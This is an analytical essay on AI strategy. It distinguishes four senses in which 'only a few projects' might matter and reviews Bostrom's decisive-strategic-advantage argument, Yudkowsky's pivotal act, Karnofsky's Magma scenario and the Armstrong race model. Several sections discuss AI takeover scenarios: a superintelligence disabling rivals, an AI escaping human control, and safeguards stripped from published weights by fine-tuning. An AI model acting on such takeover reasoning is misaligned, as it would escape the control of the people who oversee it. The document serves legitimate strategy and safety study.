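# What "only a few projects" meant in AI strategy: four claims, the plans that relied on them, and the evidence

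## Four different claims that "only a few projects" can make

AI strategy is the study of how governments, companies and researchers should steer the development of advanced artificial intelligence, especially where a mistake could cause damage on a very large scale. Since about 2013, strategists have proposed building a safe system before anyone careless can build a dangerous one, keeping the number of competitors low so that none of them has to rush, regulating the largest developers, and restricting sales of the chips that AI systems run on. Many of these proposals assume that only a few projects will matter. That assumption is attractive because a government can inspect five companies but not fifty thousand.

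The premise is also vague. "Few" might refer to the developers with the best systems, the actors who could make a dangerous one, those who could use one, or those whose consent would settle the matter for everyone else. One can believe any of these versions of the premise and doubt the others, yet it is easy to offer evidence for one as though it settled another. Distinguishing them requires a few terms for how people make and run a modern AI system.

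### Training, weights, compute and inference

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI models are usually made. A model is a network of simple processing units, and each connection between two units has a numerical strength, called its weight. During training, an algorithm runs very many examples through the network and adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake, so that it gradually improves. The first and most expensive stage, pre-training, gives the model its broad knowledge and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Later stages, called post-training or fine-tuning, adapt the model to particular uses and need much less computation. The result is a file of weights, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model.

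Compute means computational resources, which include chips and the software and data centres around them. Researchers also use the word for the amount of computation used to train a model, which they measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) give about 5 × 10^25 FLOP for Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023 in the data they used. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues.

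Inference means running a trained model. When a person asks for a travel plan, for example, the model computes an answer from the weights it already has. A single answer costs a tiny fraction of what training cost, but the total can still be large because a popular system answers millions of people and newer "reasoning" models work through intermediate steps before they reply. The developer pays the large expense of training once, and anyone who downloads or steals the weights avoids it.

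### The four claims

One more term needs fixing. The danger level is the capability at which a system could cause the harm that a given strategy aims to prevent. Strategists set it in different places. A plan against terrorists who use AI to design a pathogen has one danger level, and a plan against a system that escapes human control has another, probably higher. With that in hand, the four claims are these:

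- The frontier claim: few developers have systems at or near the best capability of the day.
- The training claim: few actors could train a system above a fixed level of danger.
- The deployment claim: few actors could run a dangerous system at a harmful scale, whoever trained it.
- The control claim: the agreement or compulsion of a small set of actors would be enough to restrain everyone else.

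The frontier claim uses a standard that rises as the best models improve, while the training and deployment claims use a fixed one. The control claim need not be about AI developers. It describes what would follow if the small set agreed or gave way, and leaves open whether anyone could get them to do so.

### Fixed and moving levels of capability

The frontier claim and the training claim are easy to confuse because they nearly coincide when the best system in the world first crosses the danger level. At that point, only a developer at the frontier can train a dangerous system. Before then, nobody can, whether there are three developers at the frontier or thirty. Afterwards, the number of developers at the frontier and the number who can train a dangerous system diverge.

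Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a simple model of why they part. Suppose a developer spends *i* dollars on training compute. The price of hardware determines how many operations the money buys, *b* = *f_h*(*i*), and the quality of the algorithms determines what performance those operations yield, *p* = *f_a*(*b*). Put together, performance is a function of spending, *p* = *f_c*(*i*) = *f_a*(*f_h*(*i*)). Chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, so the same spending buys more performance at a later time:

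*f_c*^(*t*+1)(*i*) > *f_c*^*t*(*i*)

Let *p*\* be the fixed level of performance at which a system becomes dangerous, and let *c_t* be the least anyone must spend to reach it at time *t*. Because the function rises with time, *c_t* falls. The training claim is about how many actors can spend at least *c_t*, and that number grows as *c_t* falls. The frontier claim is about how many actors have performance close to the highest at time *t*. If budgets stay the same and everyone has the same chips and algorithms, the biggest spenders stay in front, however far *c_t* has fallen.

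Pilz and colleagues call the fall in price the access effect and the rise in what each budget can buy the performance effect. Both ideas come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020), which developed them for training data instead of compute. Pilz and colleagues follow an unspecified "Capability X" through four dates. At first, no actor can train a model that has it. Next, only the largest investor can. A company with a moderate budget can do so at the third date and an individual at the fourth, by which time the largest investor has a considerably more capable model. The price can fall steeply. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of test pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

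The model holds budgets constant and gives every developer the same technology, and neither assumption is true. Leading companies have raised their spending much faster than others, which widens the gap at the top without slowing the followers. They also keep some of their algorithmic discoveries secret, which does slow the followers. Pilz and colleagues point out that performance ceilings can narrow the gap. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, after which leaders had little left to gain and laggards could catch up. The number of developers at the frontier may therefore rise, fall or stay the same, but none of these would stop the number above a fixed level from growing.

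Kumar and Manning quantified the contrast for models rather than developers. In April 2025, their median forecast was that the number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a threshold European law uses to identify the models it regulates most closely, would rise from 23 at the end of 2024 to 165 (90 per cent interval 103 to 306) at the end of 2028. For models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, their median forecast stays at 14 to 16 a year.

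The two series are not quite comparable, since the count over the fixed line adds up all models so far and the moving count includes only each year's new ones. Subtracting each year's median from the next corrects for this, and the number of new models over the fixed line still rises, from about 22 in 2025 to about 48 in 2028. A more serious problem is that the moving count stays steady largely because of the method. Kumar and Manning assume that developers will keep dividing compute between large and small models roughly as they did from 2017 to 2023, which almost guarantees a level number near the top. Their historical counts are therefore better evidence. Models above 10^23 FLOP rose from 2 in 2020 to 54 in 2023, while the yearly number within a factor of ten of the largest went from 7 to 19, 16 and then 11 over the same period.

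Training compute is an imperfect measure of how dangerous a model is. As algorithms improve, 10^25 FLOP can train a more capable model, so the number of actors that have reached a given capability should grow faster than the number that have used a given amount of compute. Some dangerous models may never have needed much compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what the language model GPT-3 took, and Pilz and colleagues note that similar tools could help design biological weapons.

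### Who can run a system, and who can stop one

The actors who can deploy a dangerous system generally include those who can train it, along with anyone else who obtains the weights or access to the running model. On the scale that Bengio and colleagues describe, a developer may keep a model entirely private, offer it through an app, let other companies' software send it requests, let customers fine-tune it, or publish the weights for anyone to download. As long as the model runs only on the developer's own machines, the developer can watch what users do and refuse some of it. Once the weights are published, the developer loses this control and cannot recall the file, and users can remove the model's safeguards by further training. Theft would have much the same result, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025.

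A single release can therefore make the deployment claim false overnight while the training claim stays true. It may also weaken the training claim, because someone who downloads a model just below the danger level and fine-tunes it past that level has trained a dangerous system for a small fraction of the original cost. Counting only the actors who can afford to train one from scratch would miss that person.

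Conversely, if hardly anyone can run a dangerous system at a harmful scale, then probably hardly anyone can train one, because a developer with enough chips for training usually has enough to run many copies afterwards. But a group might spend all its money renting a data centre for three months, then have excellent weights and no hardware to run them on. How often this matters depends on what counts as a harmful scale. If one copy on one machine can give a poisoner the missing instructions, having the weights is nearly enough to cause harm. If the harm requires a hundred thousand copies working at once, the deployment claim may remain true long after the weights are public, because few actors have that much hardware.

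The control claim differs most from the other three. Having only a few leading developers does not guarantee control, since three frontier developers might belong to hostile states and refuse every agreement. Even if they agreed not to train a system, a fourth developer that was a year behind and had signed nothing might train it. Control may also be possible with many developers, if they all depend on the same few suppliers. Pre-training needs enormous numbers of chips, and Bengio and colleagues observe that this makes it particularly sensitive to policies on access to computational resources. If two firms make all the suitable chips, a government with power over those firms has some power over every developer in the world.

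### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, three developers are near the frontier, and none has a dangerous system yet. One of them then trains a system that crosses the danger level. Over the next two years, the other two do the same, as do three smaller developers once the price falls far enough for them to afford it. The original three stay well ahead. Finally, one of the smaller developers publishes its weights, and thousands of companies, universities, criminals and hobbyists have the hardware to run them. Two firms supply the chips throughout. Nobody steals any weights, and until the publication, no developer lets outsiders use its dangerous models.

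| Date | Near the frontier | Able to train a dangerous system | Able to run one | Chip suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the first dangerous system | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| On the day of the first dangerous system | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two years later | 3 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| After the weights are public | 3 | 6 | thousands | 2 |

A commentator who looked only at the frontier would report at all four dates that three projects matter. A treaty between those three, signed before the first dangerous system, would bind everyone then in a position to build one. Two years later, it would leave out half of the developers able to do so. After the publication, it would do almost nothing to prevent the harms that the published model can do. The leaders' newer systems might pose worse dangers, and for a strategy that sets a higher danger level, the count of developers able to build a dangerous system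 would start again from zero.

The last column is constant as well, but it misleads in a different way. If the two suppliers had refused to sell to newcomers from the beginning, the three smaller developers might never have trained anything dangerous. If the suppliers had refused only after the model was published, they could still have hindered a seventh developer, but not the thousands of people running the model on chips they already owned. The control claim is therefore plausible early on and false later, even though there are two suppliers at every date. Testing that claim requires both counting the members of the small set and finding out what they could still prevent.

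If the harm instead required ten thousand chips running together, the entry "thousands" might shrink to thirty or forty, nearly all of them large companies and governments. A deployment claim that looked hopeless would become arguable, even though the model and its release had not changed.

### When, what and who

The example shows that a claim needs a date. Some strategies require only that few actors be able to build a dangerous system at first, for as long as the leader needs to use its lead (the time before the next developer reaches the same capability). Nick Bostrom's 2014 argument that one project might get far enough ahead to dictate the future is an example. Permanent inspection requires the number of such actors to stay low for decades. Pilz and colleagues take an intermediate position. They argue that overseeing the largest investors deals with the most severe risks for a time,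 and that society should use this time to prepare its defences before the capability spreads. For them, the length of this period matters more than the number of actors at its start.

A claim about "only a few projects" also needs to specify what is being counted. Strategists write of laboratories, companies, countries and "projects" as if these were interchangeable, but the six developers in the example could be six companies in six countries or six companies in one. The difference matters to a diplomat, though not to an antitrust lawyer, because a single government could in principle command all six companies if they were in one country. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, drew on the same distinction in a note he contributed to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He wrote that new technologies usually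 spread throughout the world or, in wartime, stay within one country or coalition. In the wartime case, many firms have the technology but only one country or coalition does.

The number of models can also differ from the number of developers, because one company may release several large models in a year. Kumar and Manning offer a rough way to work out the maximum number of developers. If the largest training run of a year uses half of that year's training compute, at most two developers can have worked at that scale; if it uses a twentieth, at most twenty can have. The true number may be well below the maximum.

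The remaining ambiguity is whether a project's size refers to the group that builds a system or the group that controls it. Bostrom distinguishes the two, according to Grace's summary of the chapter, and uses the Manhattan Project as an illustration. At its peak the project employed about 130,000 people, most of them construction workers and plant operators, but the American military and, above it, the government made the decisions. The size of the workforce was therefore almost no guide to how many people had a say in the bomb's use.

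With AI, by contrast, controllers can far outnumber builders. Grace adds that the people who make decisions for an AI project need not be the people who make decisions for the AIs it produces. A company might sell versions of one system to many organisations, each of which adapts it to its own goals. Together, the copies could be more capable than the rest of humanity and still give no one a commanding position, because they would be serving different organisations. The training claim would hold in its strongest form, with only one builder, even though many organisations controlled the copies. Anyone who hoped to restrain the system's use would have to work through the builder, which might be easy if the copies ran on the builder's machines, or else deal with the many organisations using it.

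When a strategist writes that only a few projects will matter, we need to know which of the four claims the strategy needed, at what danger level and for how long, and whether the evidence at the time supported that claim. Hindsight can mislead on the second question, because a claim could be reasonable on the evidence available in 2014 and later prove false, or prove true only by luck.

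## The view that one leading project could act before others catch up

Some strategists think the order in which AI projects finish matters more than how many there are. If the first project to build a powerful enough system could use it to stop all the others, the number of others would make little difference. The best-known statement of this idea is in the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later added a deadline for the first project to act. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described a milder version in which the leader works with other institutions.

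### How a lead of months could become permanent

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human ability in practically every field. Bostrom calls the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence the takeoff, and asks whether one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage during it. He defines this as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A project with that advantage might then suppress its competitors and form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a tyranny or a ruling AI.

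The argument begins with Bostrom's comparison of when the United States and the Soviet Union acquired six strategic technologies. The follower was about 49 months behind with the fission bomb, 36 with the fusion bomb, 4 with satellites, 1 with human spaceflight, 4 with intercontinental missiles and 60 with missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. Spying, published research and the knowledge that the technology was possible often helped the follower. Bostrom still doubts that lags will disappear, because a team that sees a rival's better approach may need many months to switch to it.

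Six races between two superpowers are a small sample, and all six required heavy engineering. Bostrom suggests that mathematical inventions may resemble AI more closely. British government cryptographers knew two central ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, a few years before academics rediscovered them in 1976 and 1978.

Whether a lead of this size matters depends on how long the takeoff lasts. *Superintelligence 6*, the instalment of Katja Grace's reading group on Bostrom's preceding chapter, describes a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one days at most. The first project would almost certainly finish a fast takeoff before the second had started, whereas several projects would go through a slow one at the same time.

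Suppose that a moderate takeoff lasts a year and the leader enters it six months before the follower. Each project takes nine months to reach what Bostrom calls the crossover, where the system contributes more to its own improvement than its builders and the outside world do together, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12. The follower starts in month 6 and reaches the crossover in month 15. In Bostrom's view, the leader could use the months between to disable its competitors.

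A simple equation shows why the end of the process is so fast. Bostrom takes the rate at which a system's intelligence *I* improves to be the effort applied to improving it, *O*, divided by its resistance to improvement, *R*:

*dI*/*dt* = *O*/*R*

In one illustration, people supply a constant effort *c*, the system adds effort equal to its own intelligence, and resistance falls as 1/*I*. Then

*dI*/*dt* = (*c* + *I*) × *I*

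Early on, the system doubles in capability every 18 months. After the crossover, where *I* = *c*, the next doubling takes only 7.5 months, and the equation reaches infinity 18 months after the crossover. Shortly before that, the leader is a thousand times as capable as it was at the crossover. A follower on the same curve, still six months behind, has not quite quadrupled in capability since its own crossover, so the leader is more than 250 times as capable as the follower.

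Much depends on the assumption that resistance keeps falling. If resistance stayed constant and the systems did all the work themselves, growth would be exponential and the leader would stay ahead by a fixed ratio. Bostrom presents the curve as an illustration and notes that physical limits would eventually flatten it.

Bostrom also considers whether followers could copy the leader. Imitation usually narrows the gap between projects, and a government might confiscate or break up a successful one. But a follower that drops too far behind may no longer understand what the leader is doing well enough to copy it. The leader might also stop leaks or sabotage its rivals. An AI system that did its own research would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to hire or bribe.

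The American nuclear monopoly shows that a long lead is possible, but it is weak evidence of what a leader can achieve with one. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who advocated threatening or launching a first strike to preserve the monopoly. In 1946 the American government instead proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency, but Stalin rejected it. A participant in Grace's reading group doubted that the early bombs could have defeated the Soviet Union, since it had recovered from losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942.

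Bostrom replies that a superintelligence might face fewer obstacles. Governments dislike risking everything, and conspirators fear that a smaller faction will push them out once they have won, but a single artificial agent might have neither worry. A larger technological gap would also make acting less destructive. Disarming every other country without killing anyone would be far more tempting than nuclear war.

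### Small and secret projects

Bostrom thought the winning project could be small. Some routes to superintelligence, such as copying a human brain in software, would need a great deal of equipment and expertise. With AI, however, the last crucial idea might come from a small team or even one person who combined decades of other people's work. Bostrom thought this more likely if most of the earlier progress was public and the final system was simple, with few parts that needed careful tuning.

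Such a project would be hard for a government to find. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that AI research needed only a personal computer, and some of the theory only pen and paper. Intelligence agencies could identify most of the capable researchers from their papers, degrees and online discussions. But a project that had been secret from the start might pass as ordinary software development. Only skilled analysts reading its code could tell the difference, and they would have time to examine only a few suspects.

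Watching the several best-funded projects might be enough to identify the leader, but preventing all unauthorised work would require much wider surveillance. Agencies might also fail to look. Bostrom suggests that industry lobbying, political controversy or the field's reputation for hype could keep officials from taking a warning seriously, and notes that a few physicists had to work hard to get the Manhattan Project started.

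These possibilities make Bostrom's argument distinct from the training claim. Even if thousands of groups could take the final step, a fast takeoff would leave only the first able to decide what happened next. Training costs now make a winner working alone much less plausible than it seemed in 2014. A project hidden inside a large company or a government is easier to imagine.

### Yudkowsky's deadline

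In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a human's, will kill everyone. Points 4 to 7 concern competition. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips commonly used to train AI, are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms. So two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, Yudkowsky writes, five other actors will be able to do so as well, followed by weaker and weaker ones. In his view, if all the powerful actors held back together, they would only postpone the deadline, unless hardware and software progress both stopped everywhere.

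Yudkowsky therefore argues that building a weak, harmless AI achieves nothing lasting, because a less careful developer will catch up and build a dangerous one six months later. He concludes that someone must use a powerful AI to perform a pivotal act, one large action that prevents others from building a catastrophic AI, while the actors with AGI are still "few or one".

Yudkowsky's standard example of a pivotal act is burning all the GPUs in the world. He does not recommend this, and offers it as a slight overestimate of how powerful the act would have to be. He also denies that a weak, safe system could do the job. If there were an easy way to stop everyone from building AGI, people could use it now without AI, and nobody has named one. But a system strong enough to destroy the world's GPUs would also be extremely dangerous, so its builders would first have to solve alignment, the problem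 of getting an AI to reliably do what they intend. Yudkowsky thinks survival would require a pivotal act, but he thinks builders are not on course to solve alignment and does not expect anyone to carry one out.

Yudkowsky needs the frontier claim, a very strong assumption, to hold for a short time, and he expects the training claim to fail soon after. If the training claim held for fifty years, there would be no need to act quickly. He also rejects the voluntary form of the control claim, because an agreement among the strongest actors would leave out weaker ones who arrive later.

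The figure of five actors in two years is not based on a calculation, and the same passage also uses intervals of six months, one year and three years. The figure is best read as a guess at the order of magnitude. The argument would still hold with three or twenty actors in two years, but not with twenty in two weeks, because then nobody would have time to act.

The step from a short window to a single drastic act is more open to dispute. Yudkowsky's argument that no weak act exists assumes that people can already do anything they could do with modest help from AI. But governments may already be able to shut down dangerous projects and not yet want to. A frightening demonstration by a leading developer might change their minds without giving anyone new physical powers.

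### Could a small group outrun the world?

Paul Christiano objected to Bostrom's picture in 2014, in his note for Grace's reading group. He argued that a small group with better technology would still do further research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless the technology was good enough to make up for the group's size. He also argued that the group would usually sell or lease its technology, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else.

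One reader thought this threshold was too high because a project could dominate the world economy without controlling half of it, and could steal what it did not produce. Christiano answered that a 10,000-fold gain would leave the team with only a modest share of world output, and that after a 1,000-fold gain the team would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. He thought governments were more likely to seize a rich company's assets than the company was to rob the world.

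Christiano allowed two exceptions, however. Very fast gains in capability, especially unexpected ones, could produce a decisive advantage, and so could a sudden change in what resources are worth. A company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might hold 90 per cent if AI research abruptly became what mattered most. He thought both exceptions unlikely. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Grace quotes in the same discussion, was also sceptical of sudden jumps. In nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference.

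In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) tried to show that one project could gain such an advantage without a sudden jump in AI progress. He accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's prediction that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that several times in the past three centuries, a great power with a 30-year technological lead could have conquered the rest of the world. The Germany of 1939, for example, would have had a huge advantage over the entire world of 1910. If everything happens 10 times faster, a 3-year lead should be worth what a 30-year lead was worth then, and if it happens 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 years would be enough. Kokotajlo saw a 30 per cent or greater chance that a single project or AI would gain the ability to dominate in such a future.

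In Kokotajlo's model, each project can use every public innovation as well as its own secret ones, so the project with the most secret innovations has the best technology, even if its rivals together discover far more. Kokotajlo assumed that leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research, and that investors or governments would support a secretive project for several years. He noted that DeepMind was then losing its parent company around a billion dollars a year.

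Christiano disputed the assumption about money, arguing that a project that sells its technology can reinvest the income, while one that refuses to sell will soon be poor in comparison if the economy is growing very fast. But a company can charge people to use a model without showing them how it works, so selling does not require giving up all secrecy. The comparison with the Industrial Revolution also relies on evidence from great powers, which are much larger than an AI project. A project that spends a billion dollars a year is about a hundred-thousandth the size of the world economy and would need roughly 17 doublings to match it.

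In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo wrote that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time, which is the most serious flaw in his argument. If the leader has 90 secret ideas and its rivals discover 30 a year, its lead is three years. If research becomes ten times faster and the rivals discover 300 a year, the same 90 ideas give it a lead of less than four months. The leader would need 900 secret ideas to keep its three-year lead.

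The leader's own research also speeds up, but this helps it keep its lead only to the extent that the speed-up comes from its own work. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. If each accelerates under its own power, the distance between them grows and the gap in time stays at three seconds. If 90 per cent of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, the gap in time shrinks dramatically. The wind represents public research, which speeds up both projects. If the leader produces only a small share of overall progress, keeping a three-year lead would be almost as hard as it would have been for a 20th-century country to extend a three-year lead to thirty years.

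The correction weakens the argument for a gradual takeoff more than it weakens Bostrom's. After Bostrom's crossover, most of the leader's progress comes from its own system, so the follower shares little of the acceleration. The source of the acceleration therefore matters more than whether takeoff is gradual. Kokotajlo still thought that a company with 30 per cent of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. When a reader pressed him, he also conceded that the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas after all, which would weaken the correction.

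His assumption about leaks looks optimistic as well. Kokotajlo later said on Rodriguez's podcast that security experts at major AI companies thought the Chinese Communist Party had probably already penetrated those companies. This is second-hand, and spies inside a company may not have taken its best model, but it makes it harder to believe that a project could keep a stock of ideas secret for years.

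The two men disagreed less about countries. Christiano accepted that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that the time needed to gain such a lead would shrink as progress accelerated. *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, focuses on leads between countries. It predicts that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage and urges democracies to stay ahead of China.

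But rivals can reason in the same way. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if superintelligence would confer such an advantage and states care above all about survival, a race towards it raises the risk of war between great powers. A state that expects to lose everything in a year has a reason to attack now, so the usable lead might end well before the rival has built its own superintelligence. Bostrom had already noted that a powerful state might steal or destroy a foreign project. Kokotajlo has since moved towards a different strategy. On Lawfare's podcast, he discussed "AI 2040", a plan he co-wrote in which the United States and China open their AI research to each other so that neither has to race.

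### A lead used to contain others

Karnofsky's 2022 scenario involves a campaign rather than a single decisive act. An imaginary company called Magma believes that within a year it can develop transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It expects to have between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something similar. Magma could cause a catastrophe by releasing an unsafe system, but if it waits too long, a less careful developer could cause one.

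Karnofsky also imagines an agency called IAIA, whose name resembles that of the International Atomic Energy Agency. It could be anything from a private non-profit to a body founded by treaty. He assumes that Magma and IAIA mean well and trust each other.

At first, Magma works on alignment and protects its model weights against theft. It also seeks deals with competitors, perhaps including mergers, so that they don't have to rush. IAIA watches for dangerous projects and spreads good safety practices. Both share information selectively, because a discovery that improves safety at a careful developer may also help careless developers build more powerful systems.

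Once Magma has a powerful system it can trust, it uses the system to improve security, detect dangerous projects and do further alignment research. Customers and governments may prefer a system with a good safety record, which would bring in money to build the next one. Karnofsky hopes this will let careful developers keep a combined advantage over careless ones through several generations of AI. If that fails, IAIA might ask governments to suppress dangerous projects by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and credible threats of military force.

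This plan requires less of any one AI system than a pivotal act does, but more of institutions. The initial lead gives the careful group time, but the group has to keep renewing that lead, so the frontier claim must hold for it through the whole campaign. The plan also relies on the deployment claim, because a careless actor that stole Magma's weights could run an unsafe system without having trained one. Finally, it relies on the control claim, because IAIA can contain outsiders only if a manageable number of governments, perhaps together with chip makers and companies that rent out computing power, can stop everyone else.

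This view depends heavily on the assumption of goodwill. Karnofsky admits that each actor will tend to think its own system is safer than its rivals' and conclude that it should go first. He would find the situation nerve-wracking even if safety added only about 10 per cent to the effort of building a powerful system, because many developers might not bother with it.

### What the leader must have time to do

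All these versions need the frontier claim in a demanding form. It is not enough for few developers to be near the front. One of them, or one cooperating group, must reach the danger level first and stay ahead for long enough to make its system safe and then use it:

lead > time to make the system safe + time to act

Yudkowsky and Karnofsky both imagine a lead of about six months to a few years, and Kokotajlo's range of 0.3 to 3 years is similar. Each version of the view also depends on the deployment claim holding for as long as the lead lasts, because the lead would end as soon as someone stole the weights.

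None of these plans needs the training claim to stay true after the leader acts. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also don't need the control claim to be true before then, because they imagine an AI powerful enough to restrain everyone directly. Karnofsky does need it, because his leader depends on governments to contain the projects it does not persuade.

The view would fail if independent developers kept reaching each new level of capability within weeks of one another, even after AI systems had taken over most of the research. Gaps measured before then are weaker evidence, because Bostrom expects a modest lead to widen in capability only around the crossover, when AI does much of the work of improving AI. The view would also fail if making the system safe took longer than the lead lasted.

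## The view that fewer competitors make development safer

A developer with a short lead has a reason to skip safety work. If its nearest rival is a month behind, stopping for six months of tests probably means losing the race, and the more rivals there are, the more likely one of them is close. Some strategists therefore want few competitors, whether or not any one project could dominate the rest. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this argument mathematically.

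### How the race model works

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The outcome then depends only on the winner's AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

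The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. A team that drops every precaution gains one point, which is usually decisive if capabilities range from 0 to 0.1 and rarely matters if they range from 0 to 10. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. It does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster if *e* is 1.

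Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. The teams are in identical positions, so they all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*. But if the team would have won anyway, it has made a disaster more likely by ε. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

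ε*se*/μ = ε/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*) when μ is less than *en*, and zero otherwise. With *e* = 1 and μ = 1, it is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five.

In the model, an extra rival reduces a team's expected loss from cutting corners, because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, and it now wins less often. The extra rival does not make cutting corners any more effective. A team with no rivals would take every precaution and face no risk, so the model leaves out accidents that a careful monopolist might cause through ignorance.

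Enmity affects the risk as much as the number of teams does, because the formula contains only the product of the two. With μ still at 1, halving the enmity lowers the risk from 50 per cent to zero for two teams, and from 80 to 60 per cent for five. A strategist who accepts the model could therefore try to make the existing teams friendlier instead of reducing their number.

### What the teams know about one another

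If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on Δ, the gap between its capability and the runner-up's. The runner-up can overtake a leader with safety *s* only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. That gives it an expected value of about *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win. It holds back as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so this is the most safety the leader can afford. With *n* teams scattered at random between 0 and μ, the average gap between the top two is μ/(*n* + 1). When μ is no greater than *e*, the risk of disaster is

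1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1))

With *e* = 1 and μ = 1, the risk of disaster is 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five. Extra teams raise the risk here because they put more competitors close to the leader.

The exception arises when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take risks, while strong ones see little need to. If μ is at least *k* = *en* − *e* + 1, the risk with *n* teams is *k*^*n*/((*n* + 1)μ^*n*). With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk is about 4.7 per cent for two teams and 4.0 per cent for five. Adding teams can lower the risk because it makes a weak team less likely to win.

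| Enmity and importance of capability | What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, μ = 1 | Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| *e* = 1, μ = 1 | Only its own | 67% | 83% |
| *e* = 1, μ = 1 | Everyone's | 67% | 83% |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 4 | Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 4 | Only its own | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 4 | Everyone's | 12% | 27% |

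The exception would be hard to exploit, because the risk would rise from 4 to 27 per cent if those five teams learned one another's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues therefore say that splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams could not remember each other's capabilities.

They also find that ignorance is the safest condition, and they thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to it because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Developers now publish test scores for their new models, which brings them closer to the case where everyone's capabilities are public. But *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a later analysis, finds that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects on the risk. Teams that learn they are nearly level may take more risks, while a team that learns it is far behind may give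 up.

People may not behave like the teams in either model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people choosing between safe and unsafe development respond mainly to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race, and found that falling behind drove unsafe choices. In the public version of Armstrong's model, by contrast, the team that falls behind stays behind, and only the leader's carelessness matters.

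### Openness and the reckless competitor

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) applied this concern to whether AI developers should publish their code and discoveries. Publication gives everyone the same algorithms, so developers differ mainly in their computing power and data. Bostrom therefore expected openness to put more developers near the state of the art, with smaller gaps between them.

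In a close race, the leading project may be unable to pause. If part of the safety work takes six months and can begin only once the rest of the system is finished, a leader that does this work may be overtaken by a less careful rival. The same can happen if safety reduces performance, for instance if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A leader could accept the slower system for a while only if its rivals were far behind.

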